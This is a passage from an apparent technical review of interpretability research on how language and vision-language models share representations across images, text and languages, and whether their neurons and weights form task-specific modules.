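If the directions really differ, a single feature can't represent both without loss. In a simplified model with a single concept, the best shared direction lies halfway between the two and loses a fraction (1 − ρ)/2 of the squared strength, where ρ is their cosine similarity. For the baseball pair this would be 21%. Lee and colleagues therefore kept the two SAEs separate and matched their features afterwards. When they used the matched features to find the caption for a COCO image, the right caption ranked first 16.0% of the time, compared with 6.1% for one shared SAE and 7.1%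 for the better of two methods that force alignment during training. This is good evidence for bridging pairs, because the method never requires the paired features to point in the same direction.

The modality gap is a property of the models, since it appears without any SAE. But the proportion of single-modality features depends on both the model and the SAE, so it is a poor measure of how much a model separates images from text.

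### Models that write about images

In many newer vision-language models, an image encoder converts each small patch of a picture into a vector, and a language model processes these vectors in the same layers as its text tokens. The model is trained to predict the next word, without directly comparing images with captions.

Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, studied such a model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They had other AI models describe the image regions and the words that most activated each SAE feature, then judge whether the descriptions agreed. They did this for an ordinary SAE and for a "structured" one, trained to make each feature cover one coherent region of a picture.

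| Layer | Ordinary SAE: features with both descriptions | Of these, descriptions agree | Structured SAE: features with both descriptions | Of these, descriptions agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.2% | 29.4% | 72.1% | 33.7% |
| 10 | 77.0% | 32.7% | 48.2% | 36.6% |
| 15 | 68.1% | 32.2% | 40.4% | 34.8% |
| 20 | 65.6% | 30.8% | 54.9% | 31.9% |

So most of the ordinary SAE's features were active on both images and text, unlike in the embedding models, but they often responded to different things in each. Multiplying the two percentages shows that only 20% to 25% of the features that could be described had a matching meaning in both. One feature of the structured SAE was active on photographs of dogs and on words such as "puppy", while another was active on photographs of pugs and on the word "umpire".

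Some of the disagreement may come from poor descriptions of the images. The images that activated these features were less alike than the texts, scoring about 0.5 for similarity compared with 0.87, and a vague image description is unlikely to match a precise text one. The choice of SAE also matters. At layer 10 of the same model, 77% of features had both descriptions with one SAE and 48% with another.

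Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) found a far lower share of multimodal features in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*. They examined the first 5,000 of about 131,000 SAE features at layer 24 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B, and classified 2,291 as textual, 470 as visual and 132 as multimodal. To count as multimodal, a feature needed a description from each modality, and two separate models had to give the two descriptions a similarity score of at least 0.8. A cut-off of 0.7 gave 223 multimodal features, and a cut-off of 0.9 gave 23.

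The stricter definition explains only part of the difference from Qwen. Only 249 of the LLaVA features had both descriptions, less than 9% of those Lanza and colleagues classified. The two studies also differ in model, layer and method of description, so it is hard to tell which of these is responsible for the rest. Both suggest that features with the same clear meaning in images and text are a minority.

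### The semantic hub hypothesis

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, propose that language models convert different types of input into a common form in their middle layers, work on it there, and convert the result into the required output near the end. The name comes from a theory of human memory with a similar central hub. Their first test compares a piece of text with two inputs of another type, one that matches its meaning and one that doesn't:

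similarity(text, matching input) > similarity(text, non-matching input)

Across 1,000 captioned COCO images, matching images and captions had more similar activations than mismatched ones in two generative models, LLaVA and Chameleon. The same was true of 1,000 sound recordings and their labels in SALMONN, a model that accepts audio. Neither result required training that explicitly pulls the activations of matching inputs together, as CLIP's training does.

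Overlapping words could produce the same result when both inputs contain text, so Wu and colleagues added controls. In Llama models, "5+3" was more similar to "two plus six" than to expressions with a different value, though the two share no numbers. Wu and colleagues also compared sentences with formal descriptions of who did what to whom. Sentences were closer to the correct description than to a version with two names swapped, which contains the same words. BLOOM, an older multilingual model, did only slightly better than chance on this test.

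The inequality is a fairly weak requirement, however. The four-number example passes it because the dog photo is more similar to the dog caption (0.2) than to the cat caption (0), even though images and text are far apart. A model that passes the test represents meaning in a comparable way across types of input, but the type of input may still strongly influence where a representation lies.

The second part of the hypothesis is that people can read the common form in the model's dominant language, usually English. The logit lens provides examples. At a comma in a Python list, the middle layers of Llama-2 favoured the English word "and", which could naturally continue the list in a sentence. When LLaVA processed plain patches of red, green, blue or black, the closest word in its vocabulary was the right colour over 20% of the time in some middle layers. That is far above chance for a vocabulary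 of thousands of words, though the colour's name was not the closest word for most patches.

Interventions provide stronger evidence, because they test whether the model uses this form:

- **Arithmetic.** While a model was completing "4=1+", the researchers shifted its activation from "three" towards "two". A model that merely repeated the inserted number would write "4=1+2" and stop. At the best strength, the models instead wrote "4=1+2+1" or its equivalent in over 90% of 846 cases.
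- **Code.** In Python, "range" can take an end point alone or a start and an end. Adding the difference between the English words "start" and "end" made Llama-2 switch from the short form to the long one in up to 67% of 159 cases.
- **Images.** The researchers showed Chameleon two colours and replaced the activations for one of them with a vector built from English colour words. At the best layer, the model named the new colour and still named the other colour correctly in over 80% of 48 cases.
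- **Sound.** Adding the difference between two animals' names changed how likely SALMONN was to say that the animal in a recording was a mammal.

These tasks are simple, and the percentages are for the best settings. Still, the results show that directions from English text can alter how a model processes code, pictures and sounds. That would be hard to explain if each type of input had a completely separate system.

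### Sharing between languages

The evidence for sharing is strongest for languages. In 2024, Wendler and colleagues gave Llama-2 simple tasks such as translating single words between languages other than English. In the middle layers, the English word often ranked above the word in the output language when read with the logit lens, and this order reversed only near the final layer.

Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary text. When Llama-3 processed 1,000 passages of Chinese Wikipedia, neither the next Chinese token nor its English translation was readable in the early layers. The English token was more probable from layer 17 until about layer 31, where the Chinese token overtook it.

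This could mean that the model translates everything into English, or that it uses a form that belongs to no language but lies closer to English words. In another model, Baichuan-2, whose training text was mostly Chinese, the middle layers were closer to Chinese even when the input was English. BLOOM was trained on a more balanced mix of languages, and no language clearly dominated its middle layers. Yet across 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, translations were more similar than unrelated sentences in all the models tested, including BLOOM. So models can share meaning between languages without using English as the common form, and the dominant language probably reflects the training data.

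Activation patching experiments support the idea that models represent a concept separately from the language it is expressed in. Dumas and colleagues reported in 2024 that they could change which word a model translated without changing the output language, and the reverse. They also replaced the activation for a concept with its average over several languages. This slightly improved the translations, whereas the average should have been useless if each language had its own unrelated code.

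Anthropic's 2025 study of circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku found both features shared between languages and features specific to each language. When researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, largely the same features represented smallness and the idea of an opposite. Other features tracked the language of the prompt and helped to select "large", "grand" or "大". Replacing the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" changed the answer to a synonym in each language. The proportion of features shared between languages was also more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

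Some neurons nevertheless specialise in a language. In 2024, Tang and colleagues searched several models for neurons that were active much more often in one language than in others, and found them mainly in the first and last layers. Switching off the neurons for one language damaged the model's performance in that language far more than in others. Their location makes sense because a model has to recognise French words in its first layers and choose French words in its last. It may also help to explain why Claude kept writing Spanish after Anthropic's researchers swapped the Spanish direction in its middle layers for the French one.

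Later work suggests that English can have an advantage even within the shared part. Schut, Gal and Farquhar reported in 2025 that several models produced English-like representations for words that carry a lot of meaning before converting them to the output language. They also found that steering worked better with directions from English text than with those from the output language. Wu and colleagues had found English and output-language directions about equally effective when they used words such as "good" and "bad" to change the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text. Directions from English text can therefore be useful in other languages, but may not work equally well in all of them.

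### Which layers and models share most

CLIP's image and text encoders share no weights, and their outputs only have to rank the right caption above the wrong ones, so image and text embeddings can stay in separate regions. A generative model processes both in the same layers and has to answer in words, which makes it more likely to reuse what it has learned from text. The two types are hard to compare directly because researchers have mostly studied final embeddings in CLIP-like models and middle layers in generative ones.

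The middle layers of language models share the most between languages, and the first and last layers are the most specialised. The evidence on images fits this pattern less well. In Qwen, the proportion of ordinary SAE features active on both images and text fell steadily between layers 5 and 20, while the proportion with matching meanings hardly changed. The image encoder has already processed a picture extensively before layer 1, so the language model's early layers may not be an early stage of processing for pictures as they are for words.

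In CLIP's embedding space, a photograph of the Eiffel Tower is probably closer to a photograph of a dog than to the word "Paris", so modality has more influence than topic. The language experiments show that a model's middle layers place the French sentence about the leaking tap closer to its English translation than to an unrelated English sentence. They don't show whether it is also closer to that translation than to an unrelated French sentence. Comparing those two distances layer by layer would show where topic outweighs language.

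## Grouping by computational role

In a model's middle layers, the representation of a French sentence lies close to that of its English translation. The sentences share subject matter, but they also require much of the same processing, such as working out who did what to whom, and either could explain the closeness. To separate subject matter from computational role, researchers compare which parts of the network different tasks use.

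Related tasks must share a functional module's units, and disabling those units must harm these tasks but largely spare unrelated ones. Neither condition is enough alone. Every task might share some units simply because the whole model depends on them. Removing the six Llama neurons that make a vowel more likely after "an" affects little else, but they aren't a module because they serve a single behaviour rather than a family of tasks.

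Suppose a researcher finds the units that matter most for addition and disables them. If accuracy on subtraction falls from 90% to 50% while accuracy on grammar stays at 90%, the units look like part of a module for arithmetic. If grammar falls to 50% as well, they serve some general purpose. If neither falls, they are specific to addition. The researcher should also disable the units that matter most for grammar, because arithmetic might just be more fragile. If that harms grammar but not addition, a difference in fragility can't explain both results.

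Small networks can develop specialised groups of units without being explicitly trained to. In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks on many tasks at once, and groups of units formed that were each used for only one task. This fits the second condition better than the first, because a group that serves one task doesn't show that related tasks share anything.

### Forty-six tasks in six large models

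In August 2026, Han and colleagues tested both conditions on six open language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), reasoning about physical objects, and reasoning about people. They chose these domains because each corresponds to a separate network in the human brain.

Every task consists of pairs of inputs that differ in one detail, which changes the right answer. In a language task, "Some customers know these" should continue with "men", and "Some customers know this" with "man". An arithmetic task pairs "132 − 129 =" with "130 − 129 =". In a physical task, the question is whether a surface, either charcoal or a steel knife, absorbs or reflects a flashlight's beam. In a social task, the question is how Ali feels after winning or losing a competition. The researchers kept only pairs on which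 the model got both answers right, and dropped a task for any model that got both right on fewer than 60% of pairs. Guessing would give 25%.

They then used attribution patching at the last token before the answer to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributed to the right answer. For each task, they kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest positive scores, which is 1,311 neurons in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest. They compared tasks by Jaccard overlap, the number of neurons on both tasks' lists divided by the number on at least one.

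The average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for two from different domains. To test the second condition, the researchers disturbed the top neurons for one task while the model worked on another, replacing each neuron's activation with its value on the other input of the pair. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

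| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss of accuracy within the domain (points) | Loss in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The overall averages slightly overstate the effect, because formal reasoning has the most tasks and supplies 190 of the 290 same-domain pairs. Weighting the four domains equally gives an overlap within domains of 11.4% and an accuracy loss of 19.1 points, which is still a large contrast with unrelated tasks.

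Language comes closest to being a module. Disturbing its neurons hardly affects reasoning, and disturbing the reasoning neurons lowers scores on language tasks by only 0.4 points. The evidence for a module is weakest for social reasoning. Disturbing other social neurons lowers scores on social tasks by 7.9 points, while disturbing neurons from other domains lowers them by 3.7 points, and the difference isn't statistically significant.

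The researchers also sorted the tasks into four groups based only on their overlaps. They compared these groups with the four domains using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones, and got 0.78. However, most of the top neurons for all four domains lie in the same middle and late layers, and only language has many in the early ones.

In one example, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-32B how leaving a rubber band in a hot car would change it. When they set the language neurons to zero, the model still got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. Setting the physical reasoning neurons to zero instead led it to draw the wrong conclusions in grammatical sentences. This was only one question, and the researchers had to zero the top 5% of neurons to produce visible effects.

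The size of the losses depends on what replaces the neurons' activity. Values from the other input cause the largest losses because they push the model towards the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, formal reasoning lost 32.9 points with values from the other input, 8.0 with averages and 6.2 with zeros. Physical reasoning lost 14.9, 1.8 and 3.7 points respectively. The contrast between domains held with all three methods. The smaller losses with averages and zeros mean that the model can usually do without these neurons, though they still affect its output when their values are misleading.

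### How much overlap is a lot

The neuron lists for unrelated tasks have a Jaccard overlap of 3.0%, about 60 times what chance predicts. If each list contained a random 0.1% of the neurons, about 0.1% of the neurons on one list would also be on the other, giving a Jaccard overlap of about 0.05%.

In the smallest model, the overlaps were 11.1% within domains and 3.2% across them. This means that two lists of 1,311 neurons share about 262 if the tasks are from the same domain, about 81 if they are from different domains, and one or two if the lists are random.

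Unrelated tasks must share some neurons because they use the same layers, but this can't explain much of the overlap. If every task drew its neurons at random from the same tenth of the network, the overlap would be only 0.5%. To reach 3.0%, they would all have to draw from the same 1.7%. So the models probably have a small pool of neurons that help with very different tasks, perhaps because every task ends with choosing a short answer.

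Still, 12.9% is far from complete sharing. It means that two related tasks have about 23% of their top neurons in common. These figures fit better with a loose group of neurons from which each task uses its own selection than with a fixed set that switches on for every problem of one kind, as the word "module" may suggest.

The boundaries of the groups also depend on how many neurons a researcher keeps. Han and colleagues repeated the comparison with longer and shorter lists. The last column gives the overlap between random lists of the same length.

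| Neurons kept | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Random lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.025% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

Related tasks share more than five times as much as unrelated ones when the lists are shortest, but only 1.4 times as much when they are longest. Disturbing 5% of the neurons in Qwen2.5-32B similarly lowered performance by 43.0 points on related tasks and 16.6 on unrelated ones. The specialisation is concentrated in the neurons with the largest effects, while a much larger number with smaller effects contribute a little to almost every task.

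### Could subject matter explain the groups?

Tasks in the same domain also tend to share a topic. Physical tasks mention objects and materials, while social tasks mention people and feelings. A network that grouped neurons by topic might therefore produce the same four groups.

Han and colleagues address this partly with GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. It does fairly well on the language tasks, getting both inputs of a pair right 77% of the time. On the reasoning tasks it does so only 3% to 9% of the time, well below chance, because it usually ranks the same answer higher for both inputs. Related tasks overlapped 2.7 times as much as unrelated ones in GPT-2, but the ratio fell to 1.6 without the language tasks. GPT-2 can represent the difference between words for objects and words for feelings, so Han and colleagues argue that topic alone doesn't produce the separate reasoning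 domains.

This is useful evidence that the texts themselves don't create the pattern. But even the smallest of the large models has almost 200 times as many parameters as GPT-2, so GPT-2 differs from them in much more than its ability to solve the tasks. It presumably represents topics less well too. An early checkpoint of one of the large models, saved before it could reason, would be a closer comparison.

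The other control measures how similar the tasks' prompts are and checks whether those similarities give the same four groups:

| Basis for grouping the tasks | Agreement with the four domains |
|---|---|
| Shared top neurons | 0.78 |
| Sentence vectors from SBERT, a network trained to judge similarity of meaning | 0.39 |
| GloVe word vectors, built from co-occurrence | 0.36 |
| Shared words, with rare words counting more | 0.12 |
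| Qwen2.5-32B's initial token vectors | 0.04 |

Shared neurons match the domains much better than any measure of prompt similarity does. A regression also predicted the overlap in neurons between two tasks from the similarity of their prompts and whether they belong to the same domain. Belonging to the same domain mattered whichever similarity measure was used. Its coefficient was between 0.38 and 0.47 with three of the measures, but only 0.14 with SBERT, which best captures the meaning of whole sentences. Similar meaning may therefore explain a good part of the overlap, though apparently not all of it.

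None of these controls compares the tasks' answers. The answer is a number in all nine arithmetic tasks, the number sequences and many of the code problems. A neuron that helps choose between two numbers just before the answer would count as a shared neuron for formal reasoning, even if it plays no part in working out which number is right. Physical and social tasks have more varied answers, but several share a prompt template. For example, seven of the nine physical tasks show the model two solved examples in the same layout. Some of the overlap may come from these similarities in answers and prompts, but it isn't possible to tell how much from the published averages.

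### Grammatical tasks with different circuits

Hanna and colleagues got a less clear-cut result with five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They studied five tasks that require correct linguistic form, including subject-verb agreement, choosing "she" after a woman's name, and giving the plural of invented words such as "trult". They also studied five that require reasoning or knowledge, including naming capitals, choosing a year later than a given one, and remembering which object is in which box.

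For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that recovers at least 85% of the model's performance. Their circuits consist mainly of edges, the connections through which one attention head or MLP layer influences a later one. On average, the circuit for subject-verb agreement contained 0.71% of a model's edges, and the circuit for recalling an object's colour contained 3.00%.

They measured overlap with the same formula as Han and colleagues, but called it intersection over union. The median overlap was 0.15 between two grammatical tasks (including tasks on word meaning), 0.11 between two reasoning or knowledge tasks, and 0.11 between a grammatical task and a reasoning or knowledge task. So grammatical tasks overlapped only slightly more with one another than with tasks such as naming capitals.

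These overlap scores depend partly on differences in circuit size. Even if the circuit for subject-verb agreement lay entirely inside the one for colours, their overlap would be at most 0.71/3.00, or 0.24. The researchers therefore also measured what share of one circuit lies inside another. They still found no common grammatical core inside the circuits for reasoning.

Some of what the circuits share has little to do with particular tasks. Every circuit included all of the model's MLP layers, and most of the edges common to all tasks connected MLP layers, at every depth. Leaving out these common edges shrank the circuits by half or more, but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

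The researchers then tested whether one task's circuit can perform another task. They kept one circuit intact, replaced activity everywhere else, and measured how much of the second task's performance survived, which they call cross-task faithfulness. It can differ from overlap because overlap counts every edge equally. For example, two circuits with 100 edges each that share 20 have an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11. The first circuit may still perform the second task quite well if those 20 edges contribute most to performance on that task, but it will fail if they contribute almost nothing.

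The two groups of tasks did separate on this measure. The median score was 0.11 for pairs of grammatical tasks and 0.14 for pairs of reasoning or knowledge tasks. For pairs with one task from each group, it was 0.01 or 0.05, depending on which group supplied the circuit. Clustering the tasks by these scores put all five grammatical tasks together. The separation was clearer when the researchers built circuits from whole components or from single coordinates of the components' outputs.

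The absolute scores are low, however. The median is 0.11, so a typical grammatical circuit recovers only about a ninth of the model's performance on another grammatical task. That is too little to say that one circuit can replace another. The result supports a family resemblance among grammatical tasks, and Hanna and colleagues are right not to claim a single grammar network.

### Why the two studies differ

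The two studies differ mainly in how much language overlaps with everything else, which was 11% in one and 1.0% in the other. Overlap within language was closer, at 15% between grammatical tasks in the smaller models and 9.9% between language tasks in the larger ones, so the larger models didn't show more sharing there.

The length of the lists could explain much of this. A circuit that recovers 85% of performance has to include many parts with small effects, whereas the top 0.1% of neurons includes only the strongest. When Han and colleagues kept 5% of the neurons, their overlaps became 14.1% and 10.2%, close to the 15% and 11% that Hanna and colleagues found. The match may be partly luck, since the two studies count different things, but we would expect it if specialisation is concentrated at the top of the ranking.

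The type of unit also affects how much overlap a study finds. An edge between two MLP layers stands for the combined effect of thousands of neurons. If grammar uses some of those neurons and arithmetic uses others, the two tasks share an edge without sharing a neuron, so counting edges makes unrelated tasks look more alike. Hanna and colleagues repeated their analysis with what they call neurons and found low overlap between all tasks. But their neurons are coordinates of the vectors that heads and MLP layers add to the residual stream, whereas the neurons in the other study lie inside the MLP layers, before a matrix mixes their outputs.

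The choice of tasks may account for much of the rest. Five of the eight language tasks in the larger study test agreement, and three of those test the same rule, that "this" goes with a singular noun and "these" with a plural one. Such near-duplicates will raise the average overlap within a domain. The grammatical tasks in the smaller study are more varied, ranging from agreement to knowing that a rose is a flower.

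It is unclear whether larger models specialise more. The GPT-2 result suggests that they might, but the ratio of related to unrelated overlap shows no clear trend with size among the six large models. It was 3.5 in the 24-billion-parameter model, 5.9 in one with 32 billion, 3.5 in one with 70 billion and 4.3 in the largest.

The two studies also test different causal claims, and both results could be correct for the same model. Suppose subject-verb agreement depends on part X, which detects whether a noun is plural, and part Y, which picks the verb. Agreement between "these" and its noun depends on X and on part Z, which picks the noun. Disturbing X ruins both tasks, so the tasks appear to belong to one module. But a circuit of only X and Y lacks Z and can't perform the second task, so its cross-task faithfulness is low. Applying both tests to the same models, tasks and units would show how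 much disagreement remains.

### Language, agreement and space

An older approach is to look for a language module directly, using a method from brain imaging called a localiser. In 2025, AlKhamissi and colleagues gave language models ordinary sentences and lists of made-up words, and selected the neurons whose activity differed most between the two. Setting their activity to zero damaged performance on language tasks. When the researchers extended the approach to reasoning, the results were mixed.

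Hanna and colleagues doubt that this identifies a language network. Some neurons in language models have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and a method that looks for large differences may pick them for that reason alone. Models depend so heavily on these neurons that storing their values less precisely can severely damage performance. Zeroing them would therefore impair language even if they had no specific role in it. A statistical test that scales each difference by the neuron's usual variation is less likely to pick neurons just because their activations are large, but zeroing a neuron that is normally far from zero can still disrupt the model. The most informative check is whether zeroing the same neurons leaves arithmetic or other tasks intact.

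A localiser can also target functions much narrower than language. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) searched seven open models for the units that respond most to each of 67 English grammatical phenomena. Different sentences containing the same phenomenon consistently activated the same units, and interventions showed that these units support the models' performance on that phenomenon.

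The models used overlapping units for agreement between subject and verb, between a pronoun and the name it refers to, and between "these" and its noun. The same pattern appeared in Russian and Chinese. Across 57 languages, those with more similar structures shared more units for subject-verb agreement. These results suggest that agreement is a meaningful category within the models, even if grammar as a whole is too broad to have one module. They also make it more likely that the five agreement tasks in the 46-task study contributed to the high overlap among its language tasks.

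Spatial reasoning may divide in a similar way. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of spatial problem. The first requires combining relations such as "A is left of B" and "B is above C", the second requires tracking which way someone faces after several turns, and the third requires following a list of movements to a final position. In models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, they looked for SAE features that respond to spatial information, and found that the three kinds of problem shared only 12% to 18% of these features.

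The low overlap fits the idea that features depend on the computation and not just the topic, but the evidence is fragile. The researchers trained SAEs at the layers where probes worked best for each kind of problem. If the features come from separate dictionaries, some would differ even for the same task, as they do between training runs with different random seeds. Both Qwen models also answered only 23% to 28% of the questions about facing direction correctly, which is close to chance, and a linear probe could barely read the direction from any layer. The reported 29% loss of accuracy after removing the relevant features is therefore hard to interpret. The result for following movements is more credible, since accuracy started at around 50% to 60% and removing the relevant features lowered it by 14.5%, while removing non-spatial features had a negligible effect.

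The same study shows that the amount of sharing can depend on how researchers rank the features. English, Chinese and Arabic versions of the problems shared some of the features that were most often active, but substantially fewer of those with the largest estimated effect on the answer. This comparison is between languages, so it doesn't show that the same would happen between tasks. Still, a map based on activity alone could be misleading, because a feature can be active in every language but influence the answer in only one.

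### Modules without a list of tasks

A study that chooses its tasks in advance can only find modules for the abilities its researchers thought of. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead let an algorithm sort neurons and texts at the same time. They recorded the activity of neurons from all layers of three Qwen2.5 models on a varied set of instructions. Before sorting, they put each neuron's activity on a common scale so that neurons with large outputs wouldn't dominate.

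The algorithm divides the neurons into K groups and the texts into K matching groups, and tries to make each group of neurons as active as possible on its own texts. It starts from a rough division and moves one neuron at a time to whichever group improves the score most. It then does the same with the texts, and repeats both steps until nothing moves. The score is the product of two quantities. One is the average activity of neurons on the texts in their own group, and the other rewards balanced groups:

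B = K / Σ 1/(|U_k| |S_k|)

Here |U_k| is the number of neurons in group k and |S_k| the number of texts. Without B, the algorithm could score well by pairing a few very active neurons with a few texts and putting everything else in one huge group. With 100 neurons and 100 texts, B is 2,500 for two groups of 50 neurons and 50 texts each, but about 2 if one group has 99 neurons and 99 texts and the other has one of each.

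The groups look sensible. With ten groups, the 3-billion-parameter model had one for programming and one for writing. With 20, the writing group split into creative, formal and professional writing. A simple classifier could also predict a text's category from the average activity of each group. In the largest model, with 15 groups, it was right 82% of the time. Groups from ordinary k-means clustering gave 79%, so the new method has only a small advantage there.

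The neurons in each group are active on the same kinds of text, as are the SAE features in clusters based on co-occurrence. Yu and colleagues named the groups from summaries of the texts that activate them most, so "mathematics" may mean the subject, the calculation or both. The method can't show how much the groups share, because it assigns every neuron to exactly one group, even if the neuron helps equally with programming and mathematics. The main experiments don't disable a group to see which tasks the model gets worse at, so the groups are only candidate modules until they are tested causally.

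### Telling role from topic

The best existing evidence for grouping by role comes from tasks that differ in topic but need similar operations. Hanna and colleagues included three such tasks: working out which of two people received a bottle, which object is in a box, and what colour a listed object is. All three require the model to keep track of which thing goes with which. The circuits for these tasks had an average overlap of 0.27, more than twice the median for all tasks. Merullo and colleagues had already found that two of these tasks share many components in GPT-2.

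In Llama-3 8B, the circuit for simple sums didn't overlap especially strongly with the circuit for choosing a later year, although both tasks involve numbers. Grouping by role predicts this, because adding two numbers and comparing them are different operations. Han and colleagues also report that arithmetic uses many of the same neurons whether the problem is written in digits or in English words, so the grouping doesn't depend only on how the text looks.

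Topic and role still coincide in most of the available tasks. Capital-to-country and country-to-capital questions had the highest overlap of any pair, at 0.43, but they share both a subject and a kind of lookup. A cleaner experiment would vary the two independently:

| | About ferries | About coins |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | A ferry carries 12 people and 5 get off. How many remain? | A shopper has 12 coins and spends 5. How many remain? |
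| Physical reasoning | A ferry fills with water. Does it float or sink? | A coin falls into a fountain. Does it float or sink? |

The questions in each row should share more neurons than those in each column if role matters more than topic, and fewer if topic matters more. The answers in each row have the same form, so the experiment would also need a version with multiple-choice letters, to make sure the model isn't just reusing neurons that choose a number. Judging by the three tracking tasks, role would probably matter more among the neurons with the largest effects. If researchers included the top 5%, the difference could be small enough to miss.

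## Modules in the wiring, and what makes them form

In the 46-task study, Han and colleagues found the language neurons by measuring their effect on the model's answers. That measurement doesn't show whether those neurons also form a structural module, meaning a set of units connected strongly to each other and weakly to the rest of the network.

Functional and structural modules can exist without each other. If someone trains two separate networks to recognise all ten digits and averages their outputs, the two halves are perfect structural modules because no weight links them, but both do the same job. Conversely, a layer could have 100 neurons for arithmetic and 100 for grammar, all with equally strong connections to the same inputs and outputs. Removing either group would harm one family of tasks, but the groups could not be identified from the connection strengths.

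In 2025, Béna and Goodman tested the link between structure and function with two small, densely wired networks joined by an adjustable number of connections. Sparse connections between the networks didn't guarantee that each would specialise. Specialisation also depended on whether the task had separable parts, and it was more likely when the networks had few resources.

### Cutting a network into clusters

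To look for structural modules, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat a network as a graph. Each neuron is a node, and an edge joins two neurons in adjacent layers. The strength of the edge is the size of the weight between them, ignoring its sign. They divide the neurons into k groups and score the division by its normalised cut:

n-cut = Σ_i W(X_i, rest) / vol(X_i)

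W(X_i, rest) is the total strength of the edges that leave group X_i. The volume, vol(X_i), is the sum of the strengths of all the edges at each neuron in the group, so an edge inside the group counts twice. A low n-cut means the groups are well separated. Dividing by the volume discourages groupings that only split off one weakly connected neuron.

For example, let neurons A and B be in one layer and C and D in the next. The edges A–C and B–D have strength 4, and A–D and B–C have strength 1.

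| Division | Strength leaving each group | Volume of each group | n-cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C and B, D | 2 | 10 | 0.4 |
| A, D and B, C | 8 | 10 | 1.6 |
| A, B and C, D | 10 | 10 | 2.0 |

The n-cut divided by k is the average share of a group's edge strength that leaves the group. For the best division here, it is 0.4/2, or 20%. A real network has far too many possible divisions to try them all, so Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering to find a good one.

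Another common measure, modularity, compares the strength inside groups with what chance would predict:

Q = Σ_i [w_i / m − (vol(X_i) / 2m)²]

Here w_i is the edge strength inside group i and m is the total edge strength. In the best division above, each group contains 4 of the 10 units of edge strength and half of the volume, so Q = 2 × (0.4 − 0.25) = 0.3.

Any network with uneven weights can be cut somewhere, so a low n-cut must be compared with a baseline. Filan and colleagues get one by shuffling the weights within each layer and clustering the shuffled network. If shuffling gives both of the 4s in the example to neuron A, the best n-cut rises from 0.4 to 1.10. A trained network is relatively clusterable if its n-cut is lower than those of its shuffled versions.

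These are some of the results for image classifiers, each divided into 12 clusters. Pruning removes 90% of the weights, and dropout switches off random neurons during training.

| Network | n-cut | Average n-cut after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 10.02 | 10.17 |
| The same, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 |
| The same, pruned, with dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 |
| Small convolutional, digits, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 |
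| VGG-16, photographs | 7.80 | 8.21 |
| ResNet-34, photographs | 6.32 | 6.38 |
| Inception-V3, photographs | 2.91 | 2.94 |

Most of these networks are more clusterable than chance predicts, but the effects are small, and the clusters are much less separate than the word "module" suggests. In the pruned digit network with dropout, about 70% of a typical cluster's edge strength leaves the cluster, compared with 77% after shuffling. The six networks trained on photographs had n-cuts only 1% to 7% below their shuffled averages. Small convolutional networks often failed the test.

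The task doesn't determine how clusterable the wiring is. When Filan and colleagues strengthened the connections within ten random groups of neurons before training, the pruned digit network ended with an n-cut of 5.75, and its accuracy stayed at about 98%.

### What the clusters do

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether such clusters specialise. They removed the part of a cluster that lies in one layer and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing each of 19 random groups of the same size from that layer.

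Unusually important clusters appeared more often than chance would predict, but the typical cluster was often unremarkable. On a scale where 1 means as important as a random group, clusters based on weights averaged 1.21 in VGG-16, 0.93 in ResNet-18 and 0.68 in a VGG network trained on smaller images.

The researchers also generated an image to excite each cluster as strongly as possible. In most of the networks, a single image could excite a whole cluster more strongly than it could a random group, so the neurons in a cluster probably respond to related visual features. However, the damage from removing a cluster was usually spread more evenly across classes than the damage from removing a random group. A cluster might therefore detect certain textures or shapes, but there is little sign of a cluster for dogs or for ships. Clusters based on correlated activity gave broadly similar results.

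### Weight masks

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) argue that neurons are the wrong units for finding functional modules, because the same neuron can carry numbers for two functions that are computed by different weights. They therefore search for the weights that a function needs.

Their method freezes a trained network and gives every weight an on/off switch. They train the switches on one subtask, with a penalty for each weight left on. The weights that stay on form the module for that subtask, and the pattern of switches is its mask. Inverting the mask removes the module and keeps everything else.

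To test whether networks reuse a function, they trained one to take four numbers and output both a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. An efficient network could learn addition once and use it twice. An ordinary feedforward network gave these accuracies:

| Weights kept | a + b | c + d |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those needed for a + b | 100% | 1% |
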